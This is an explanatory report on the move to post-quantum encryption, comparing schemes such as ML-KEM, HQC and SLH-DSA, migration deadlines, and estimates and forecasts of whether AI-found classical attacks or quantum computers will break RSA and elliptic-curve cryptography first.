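| System | What it relies on | Public key (bytes) | Locked secret or signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Structured lattices | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| FrodoKEM | Unstructured lattices | 15,632 | About 15,700 |
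| HQC | Codes with a repeating structure | About 4,500 | About 9,000 |
| Classic McEliece | A hidden error-correcting code | 524,160 | 156 |
| ML-DSA (signatures) | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| SLH-DSA (signatures) | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

Unstructured lattices are the most direct replacement for ML-KEM. CIRG describes them as less efficient but possibly offering "fewer avenues for attack". FrodoKEM, which uses them, would add about 31,000 bytes to each new web connection. That is a lot for a page that loads from a dozen servers, but negligible for a two-hour video call or a confidential design sent once a week.

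NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a backup to ML-KEM. Like McEliece, HQC relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in a code, but it does not depend on hiding a special code inside the public key, the part of McEliece that the August papers attacked. HQC's keys are much smaller than McEliece's because its codes have a repeating structure, but that structure might also help an attacker. ML-KEM involves a similar tradeoff with different mathematics. HQC would still be a useful second system in a hybrid.

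Hash-based signatures, by contrast, need only a hash function (a fingerprint method like SHA-1) for which nobody can find an input that gives a chosen fingerprint. The simplest scheme of this type is Leslie Lamport's, from the 1970s. The signer creates 256 pairs of random secrets and publishes the fingerprints of all 512. The message's fingerprint has 256 bits, and for each bit the signer reveals one secret from the matching pair, the first for a 0 and the second for a 1. Anyone can check the revealed secrets against the published fingerprints. To sign a different message, a forger would need secrets that the signer hasn't revealed.

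With 32 bytes for each secret, the public key takes 16,384 bytes and the signature 8,192. The signer can use the key only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024, combines a huge number of more compact one-time and few-time keys under a single 32-byte public key. Its smallest signatures each take about two million hash calculations to make, and its faster versions have larger signatures, up to almost 50,000 bytes. Vought's memo calls SLH-DSA a "robust fallback". The NSA's suite for national security systems uses two related methods, LMS and XMSS, to sign software and firmware. So even the devices that are hardest to update can already avoid lattices, if buyers insist on it.

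### Ben-Sasson's case for hash functions

Eli Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer who helped invent a hash-based method for proving that a computation was done correctly, thinks the world relies too heavily on structured lattices. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) argues that the points in these lattices form patterns and that "AI is exceptionally good at spotting patterns". Hash functions have fewer patterns, so he expects them to hold up better. He recommends using several types of system and being able to switch between them, rather than abandoning lattices overnight.

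Ben-Sasson is also chief executive of StarkWare, a company he co-founded whose technology relies on hash functions, so he would benefit if more people shared his view. The published evidence so far supports it. Anthropic's models improved the best attacks on the old SHA-1 hash function by less than a factor of ten, while the exponent for breaking HAWK-512 fell from 150 to 108. Researchers broke SHA-1 in 2017 by finding two files with the same fingerprint, but nobody has publicly found an input that produces a chosen SHA-1 fingerprint, which is closer to what a forger of hash-based signatures would need.

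The web needs both signatures and a way to agree on keys, and hash functions can practically provide only the signatures. Vought's memo lists SLH-DSA for signatures but nothing hash-based for agreeing on keys, because no practical method is known. In 1974 Ralph Merkle devised a way for two strangers to agree on a key using little more than a one-way scrambling function. If each side does n steps, an eavesdropper has to do about n^2. To force the eavesdropper to do 2^128 steps, each side would have to do 2^64, which would take a laptop almost 600 years per connection at a billion steps a second.

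In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved that no key-agreement scheme that uses a hash function only by feeding in inputs and reading outputs can give the two sides an exponential advantage over an eavesdropper. Later researchers showed that such a scheme can't beat the squared advantage of Merkle's scheme. Hash functions can secure the bank's signature, but the key agreement still needs lattices, codes or some other problem with structure that the key's owner can exploit. Ben-Sasson's argument for diversity still holds, but it requires more than hash functions.

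### How far the move has got

Cloudflare found that use of post-quantum encryption among the browsers and other programs that connect to its network rose from below 3% in early 2024 to over 60% by February 2026. *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* reports that 57.3% of requests to Cloudflare's network used it in the third quarter, up from 32.0% a year earlier. The lower figure does not show that use fell after February, because it apparently includes automated traffic, and bots made about 35% of requests that quarter.

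Both percentages cover key agreement but not signatures, and only on the connection between visitors and Cloudflare. Requests often travel over a second connection, from Cloudflare to the website's own server. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* separately tracks how many of those servers support the X25519 and ML-KEM hybrid. Web browsing was also easy to upgrade because a few companies could turn on the hybrid for billions of people through ordinary updates, whereas hospitals can't upgrade their scanners that way.

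| Who | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of US national security systems | New equipment | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google and Cloudflare | Their own systems | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies | Key agreement in the most important systems | End of 2030 |
| US civilian agencies | Signatures in those systems | End of 2031 |
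| US civilian agencies | Everything else | 2035 |

The January requirement applies to new purchases, so it does not mean military networks will be safe in four weeks. *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program*, by the research firm Forrester, gives 2030 as the date for phasing out older equipment in national security systems and 2035 for finishing the move to post-quantum encryption.

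For civilian agencies, the June order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030 only for key agreement in high-value and high-impact systems, although Otto reports the change without that limit. The 2035 date came from a 2022 presidential memorandum (The Hacker News, 2026), and Vought's memo keeps it for the remaining systems. Canada has set deadlines of 2031 for its high-priority systems and 2035 for the rest. The Czech Republic wants encryption changed by 2030 or in the early 2030s, according to *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list from the mobile industry trade body GSMA.

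Nearly all these dates come from forecasts about quantum computers. Google chose 2029 because of them, and Semafor reports that Aaronson agreed it would be wise to finish by then. Cloudflare moved its target to 2029 after advances in quantum hardware and software, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. US agencies had to submit their plans by 22 October, six weeks before the NSA announced the AI discoveries. The memo told them to rank their systems partly by how vulnerable they were to quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the discoveries are, chose a date at least three years earlier than the one the government set for its most important systems.

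### Copies made before the move

These deadlines don't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. A copy of a 2023 connection to a bank contains the curve points that the browser and the server exchanged, and those points determine the AES keys. The bank can adopt a hybrid, encrypt its files again or delete them, but none of this changes the copy.

In modern TLS, the two sides pick new secret numbers for each connection and throw them away afterwards, so a thief who steals the bank's long-term key can't read old recordings. An attacker who can calculate the discarded numbers from the recorded points can still read them, but has to break each connection separately unless some of the work carries over. If each connection cost $1,000 to break, an invented figure, a million recordings would cost $1 billion, and the attacker would start with the ones most likely to be valuable. Older connections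 that relied on the server's RSA key for secrecy are more exposed, because an attacker who factors that one key can read every recording made under it.

At the start of 2024, more than 97% of the traffic in Cloudflare's count had no post-quantum protection, so almost all the traffic that collectors recorded before then lacks it. People whose information is in those recordings can only try to make it less useful. They can change a password sent in 2023, but not a diagnosis or a DNA sequence.

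## Which threat comes first, AI or quantum computers

Someone who recorded an encrypted bank connection in 2023 could later decrypt it with a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, or with a fast method for ordinary computers, if AI found one. Nobody is publicly known to have either. But the quantum computer began to look closer at the end of March 2026, when two teams published new estimates on the same day.

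### Google's half a million qubits

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Physical qubits fail so often that a long calculation has to spread each piece of information over many of them and keep checking for errors. Together, these physical qubits form a logical qubit. To estimate what an attack requires, researchers therefore first work out how many logical qubits and steps it takes, and then how many physical qubits and how much time a particular type of hardware would need.

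Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, did this for the 256-bit elliptic curve behind Bitcoin's and Ethereum's signatures. Web connections use other curves of about the same size. The team, mostly from Google, describes one version of the attack that uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another that uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and these gates account for most of the running time. On superconducting chips, either version would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take 18 to 23 minutes. The best comparable earlier estimate was about 9 million physical qubits.

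The researchers assume that one physical operation in a thousand fails, that each qubit connects to only four neighbours, and that the control electronics react in 10 microseconds. They add 50% for overhead, which brings the time per gate to 15 microseconds, so 70 million gates take 17.5 minutes. The machine could do half the work before it received the victim's key, which cuts the wait to about 9 minutes. Google's chips already reach about the assumed error rate, so the main assumption is that engineers can make them almost 5,000 times larger without making them worse.

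### Ten thousand atoms

The other paper came from Caltech and Oratomic, a company that several of the paper's authors founded to build such a machine. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use single atoms held in laser beams as qubits. Lasers can move one atom across the array to another, which allows a more compact kind of error correction. The design's main memory needs fewer than four atoms for each logical qubit, whereas Google's design needs hundreds of physical qubits.

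The Caltech team also assumes an error rate of about 0.1% and a full round of error checks every millisecond. The smallest design has just under 10,000 atoms. It would take three years to break a 256-bit elliptic curve key and 120 years to break a 2,048-bit RSA key, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Designs with more atoms can run more steps at once.

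In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits designed to suppress one kind of error in the hardware itself. It also cites an estimate for trapped ions (charged atoms held by electric fields).

| Target | Hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting (Google) | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
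| 256-bit elliptic curve | Atoms (Caltech and Oratomic) | About 12,000 | 264 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Atoms (Caltech and Oratomic) | About 26,000 | 10 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Trapped ions | 20,000 | 26 days |
| RSA-2048 | Atoms (Caltech and Oratomic) | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The rows assume different hardware, so the smallest number does not show which machine is easiest to build. The atomic designs use fewer qubits but run more slowly, because moving and reading atoms is slow. Dividing 264 days by 90 million gates gives about a quarter of a second per gate, compared with 15 microseconds on Google's design.

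Speed matters a great deal to someone with many recorded connections, because each modern web connection has its own key. A machine that takes 10 days for each key could open about 36 connections a year, while one that takes 18 minutes could open about 29,000. The slower machine would still seriously threaten a signature key that stays in use for years.

In these estimates, elliptic-curve cryptography is easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA. Aaronson explains in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* that elliptic curves resist classical attacks so well that people settled on 256-bit keys, but the difficulty of a quantum attack depends mainly on key length.

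### The machines of late 2026

No existing quantum computer comes close to the requirements in any row of the table. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, a November 2026 survey, puts current devices at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. Breaking encryption also requires more than a large number of qubits.

| Machine or experiment | Physical qubits | What it did |
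|---|---|---|
| Caltech atom array | 6,100 | Held the atoms, without calculating |
| Largest fault-tolerant atom experiment that the Caltech team cites | Up to 500 | Error-corrected operations |
| Google's Willow | 105 | Calculations and tests of error correction |
| Quantinuum and JPMorganChase, November | 97 | Ran 12 logical qubits through 2,132 two-qubit gates |
| Infleqtion, September | 80 | Ran 30 logical qubits |

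Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that the Quantinuum researchers did not claim full protection against errors for their whole calculation. The title of Ivezic's *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (2026) indicates that Infleqtion's method could detect errors. Detection alone lets an operator discard a bad run and start again, which is no use for a run that lasts ten days. The largest count of logical qubits is 70, used in an autumn calculation that Rojas describes in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (2026).

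Error rates are improving quickly. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios machine. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports the company's 2 December announcement that Helios had run an error-corrected calculation while ordinary chips worked out the corrections as it went. Google's attack would need a much lower failure rate, well below one in 100 billion for each operation on each qubit, because 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates give 108 billion chances for an error.

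Quantum computers have barely begun to break small keys. In April the security company Project Eleven (2026) awarded Giancarlo Lelli a one-bitcoin prize for breaking a 15-bit elliptic-curve key. Craig Gidney, who co-wrote Google's paper, objected that the organizers should have checked that the method failed when it ought to fail. A 15-bit key has only 32,768 possible values, so a program that checks enough random guesses will find it without help from the quantum computer.

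That is poor evidence of progress, but the lack of better demonstrations is not very reassuring either. Babbush and colleagues expect progress to come in jumps, as engineers overcome each obstacle. If engineers overcome all of them before anyone breaks a 32-bit key, a 256-bit key might be broken soon afterwards.

### "If you just assume better qubits"

Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs the atomic-computing company Logiqal, says many of the Caltech team's assumptions are "untested". In *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026), he says it is "very easy" to shrink the computer "if you just assume better qubits". If physical qubits failed less often, each logical qubit would need fewer of them, so assuming a lower failure rate reduces the estimated total even if no one has built such qubits.

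Thompson competes with Oratomic, but his objection is fair, particularly about speed. He told Quanta Magazine that the team's timing was aggressive. The Caltech paper acknowledges that a recent experiment on a smaller system needed several milliseconds for a round of checks that the design completes in one millisecond. At three milliseconds per round, the 10-day attack would take a month. The assumed error rate of 0.1% is more modest.

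Another gap is how long quantum computers can keep correcting errors. Mark Saffman, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also works for Infleqtion, told Quanta that he would like to see a million rounds of error correction on 100 or 1,000 qubits. At one round per millisecond, that would take about 17 minutes, whereas the 10-day attack needs 864 million rounds.

The objection also applies more strongly to the faster designs than to the smallest one. Maria Violaris of Oxford Quantum Circuits told Physics World that the smallest design mostly combines things that laboratories have demonstrated separately, while the faster ones depend on more speculative advances. The headline figure of 10,000 atoms is therefore better supported, but that design would take years to finish the calculation. Thompson still called Google's result "hugely significant" and said organizations should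 not wait any longer to change their encryption.

### What AI contributed to the atomic design

At first, the Caltech team's algorithms performed about a thousand times worse than the plan required. Robert Huang, a co-author, then tried OpenEvolve, a tool in which language models propose changes to a program, test them and build on the best ones. He did not expect it to find anything useful. He says OpenEvolve combined earlier results in a new way, and that without it the team would probably have tried a few ideas and given up.

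Quanta reports that the AI found an error-correcting code that stores each logical qubit in about four atoms and can withstand 20 to 24 serious errors. An earlier high-performing code needed 12 physical qubits for each logical qubit and withstood up to 12 such errors. The AI also found an efficient way to work out which errors had occurred.

Dolev Bluvstein, Oratomic's chief executive, says there is "no question" that AI accelerated the work, although the draft paper did not mention it. His co-author John Preskill says people still drove the research by asking the right questions and guiding the AI. They also spent months checking its findings. If Huang is right that the team would have given up without AI, then AI had already brought the quantum threat closer by March, eight months before the Journal's report presented AI and quantum computers as rival threats.

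### The case that AI comes first

People who expect AI to break encryption first argue that a classical attack can run on existing computers, appear without warning and be shared as text, while quantum hardware improves slowly and in public. Each of these claims is partly right.

An attack that runs on ordinary computers still has to finish in a practical amount of time. Anthropic's attack on HAWK needs no quantum hardware, but it would take millions of years to break a HAWK key of a size meant for use. Rob Forbes, a security executive at the technology supplier SHI, told Alspach that with "machine speed and machine scale, I don't necessarily need quantum". He said AI can work on a problem day and night. But the best known factoring method for ordinary computers is far too slow to break a 2,048-bit key, so working nonstop helps only if it leads to a faster method.

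Pimpale makes a stronger version of this argument. Cryptographers posted about 2,300 papers to their main online archive in 2025, which suggests that only a few thousand people work in the field, and perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. AI could put in far more hours than they can. Because attacks are easy to check, a laboratory can also train each new model on slightly harder versions of a cipher. This should work well for ciphers with rounds that an attacker can defeat one at a time. Whether it would work for factoring is less clear, because a model can factor every small number with known methods.

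Users had years of warning before SHA-1 was broken, but almost none before SIKE was. Pimpale thinks an AI company that broke public-key encryption might have to keep it secret, in which case the public would get no warning. There might not be much warning of a quantum computer either. Babbush and colleagues expect developers to become more secretive as they get closer to building one, and think people may first learn of a working machine from thefts of cryptocurrency.

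The claim about spreading has the best evidence, which comes from quantum research. Google withheld the details of its attack and published a zero-knowledge proof, which let others confirm that the team had a circuit of the stated size without seeing it. Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he did not expect the secret to last the year, and it lasted two months. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published a design with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. According to Gidney, Schrottenloher had read Google's earlier papers and "put two and two together".

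A classical attack could spread in the same way, and anyone who had it could use it at once. Someone who copied Google's circuit would still need a quantum computer to run it. Aaronson notes that attackers might eventually rent one over the internet, but a company that owns a rare and expensive machine can monitor what its customers do with it, which nobody can do for every ordinary computer.

The claim that the quantum threat moves slowly is the weakest. In 2019 the standard estimate was that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. By 2025 the estimate was under a million qubits and less than a week, and in February 2026 another design reduced the number of qubits to about 100,000. These designs differ in speed and in how demanding their hardware is, so the drop in qubits overstates the progress. But the drop came almost entirely from theoretical work, so an owner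 of RSA keys who watched only the hardware would have missed most of it.

### The case that quantum computers come first

Shor's algorithm is proven to break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption on a quantum computer that can run it. No fast classical attack on either is publicly known, and nobody knows whether one exists. Scientific American, writing about the September factoring record, therefore considered quantum computing far more likely than ordinary computers to threaten RSA.

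This difference limits the chance that AI comes first, however capable the models become. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that a fast factoring method exists and, if it does, a 50% chance that AI finds it before engineers build a large quantum computer. The chance that AI breaks RSA first is then 10%. If the models were certain to find any such method first, that chance would rise only to 20%. The limit is higher if breaking any deployed system counts, because AI then has many more places to look for weaknesses.

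Saying that the quantum computer "awaits only engineering" also makes it sound easier to build than it is. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out in *Cryptopocalypse* (2026) that the world still uses RSA 32 years after Shor's discovery, and that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 on a quantum computer. He writes that plenty of people think nobody will ever build a useful one, and he is equally sceptical of the rumours about AI. His doubts about quantum computers were easier to share before error correction began to work in the laboratory, but nobody has shown that all the necessary parts work together at the necessary size.

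Now that AI is solving other long-open problems, people's long failure to find a fast classical attack is weaker evidence that none exists. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives two more examples from computer science. One is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and OpenAI's model proved in October. The other is a 2009 conjecture about quantum computing by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, which the startup Physical Superintelligence proved using an internal Claude model.

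Neither proof is evidence that a fast factoring method exists. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that a certain problem is hard, which doesn't help an attacker. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof rules out one class of quantum speed-ups that most experts already doubted, and Aaronson says it has "zero effect" on Shor's algorithm. AI can also settle a conjecture by either proving or refuting it, whereas an attacker who wants to factor large numbers needs a fast method to exist.

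The timing of the second proof is more worrying. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's list of 6 October, because he assumed the company had tried it. The startup announced its proof about a month later. If OpenAI's model did try and fail, that was a poor guide to what another model could do within weeks. A failed attempt to break RSA would also be a poor guide.

### AI working on the quantum attack

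The two threats may not be separate. AI can reduce the size of the quantum computer an attack needs, as it did for the Caltech team, or find new algorithms for the machine to run.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public contest in which more than a hundred participants and their AI agents competed to improve the most resource-intensive step in the quantum attack on Bitcoin's elliptic curve. A program checked each entry. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, and by 26 July it had fallen by 86%.

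That percentage makes the contest look more successful than it was, because the starting design was much worse than Google's. The best entry required about 50% less resources than Google's unpublished circuit. After the researchers adapted it for use in the full attack and allowed for occasional errors, the advantage was about a third, and the two teams count resources somewhat differently. It was still a large improvement in a few months on work by some of the world's leading specialists. Long and colleagues credit a combination of AI agents and human judgement.

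The estimates have kept falling. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 25 November 2026) cites a recent figure of about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates for the whole attack. Google's March version needed 70 million gates with the same number of logical qubits. Fewer gates mean a shorter run and fewer chances for an error, but the machine still needs as many logical qubits.

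AI could also help by giving quantum computers a new target, as Anthropic's November lattice attack shows. However, Aaronson wrote that the algorithm appeared impractical even on a quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm.

AI has so far helped quantum computing mainly with work that a computer can check, such as designing error-correcting codes and circuits. People still have to build the lasers, chips and refrigerators and test them at full size, which limits how much AI can speed up the development of a quantum computer. An AI-discovered attack that runs on ordinary computers, if one exists, could therefore still come first.

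### Forecasts

In the best-known survey, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts when a quantum computer would be able to break today's public-key encryption. A review of the survey, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), dates it to 9 March 2026, which is three weeks before the Google and Caltech papers came out.

| Who | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
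| 26 experts, surveyed by Mosca and Piani | 9 March 2026 | Quantum: 28% to 49% within 10 years, 51% to 70% within 15 |
| George Hotz | 16 March 2026 | AI: a fast classical factoring method in "a decade or two" |
| Craig Gidney | 1 June 2026 | Quantum: a code-breaking machine "within years" has a chance above 10% but not above 50% |
| Pierre-Luc Dallaire-Demers and colleagues | Cited in September 2026 | Quantum: a 256-bit elliptic curve broken between 2027 and 2033, under stated assumptions |
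| Scott Aaronson | 25 November 2026 | AI: some systems now in use will be broken, with no date |

Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the first iPhone, makes his prediction in *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm* (geohot, 2026). He relies on the 2002 discovery about testing primes, which is a weak precedent, and on a hunch that ordinary computers can imitate quantum ones. Dallaire-Demers's range comes from a paper he wrote with Long and others. The range depends on the kind of hardware assumptions Thompson criticizes.

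Ben-Sasson wrote on 4 December that Anthropic's lattice discovery posed no immediate threat, but that preparing for quantum computers was urgent. That fits the forecasts in the table, which give probabilities for quantum computers but not for AI. This is partly because the size of a machine is much easier to forecast than the date of an idea. An expert can compare 105 qubits with 500,000 and ask how fast the number is growing, but nobody can measure how much of a factoring method is still missing.

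Gidney's forecast is the most useful for someone who has to decide what to do. He thinks a code-breaking quantum computer is unlikely within years, but argues that even a chance above 10% is reason enough for people responsible for security to act.
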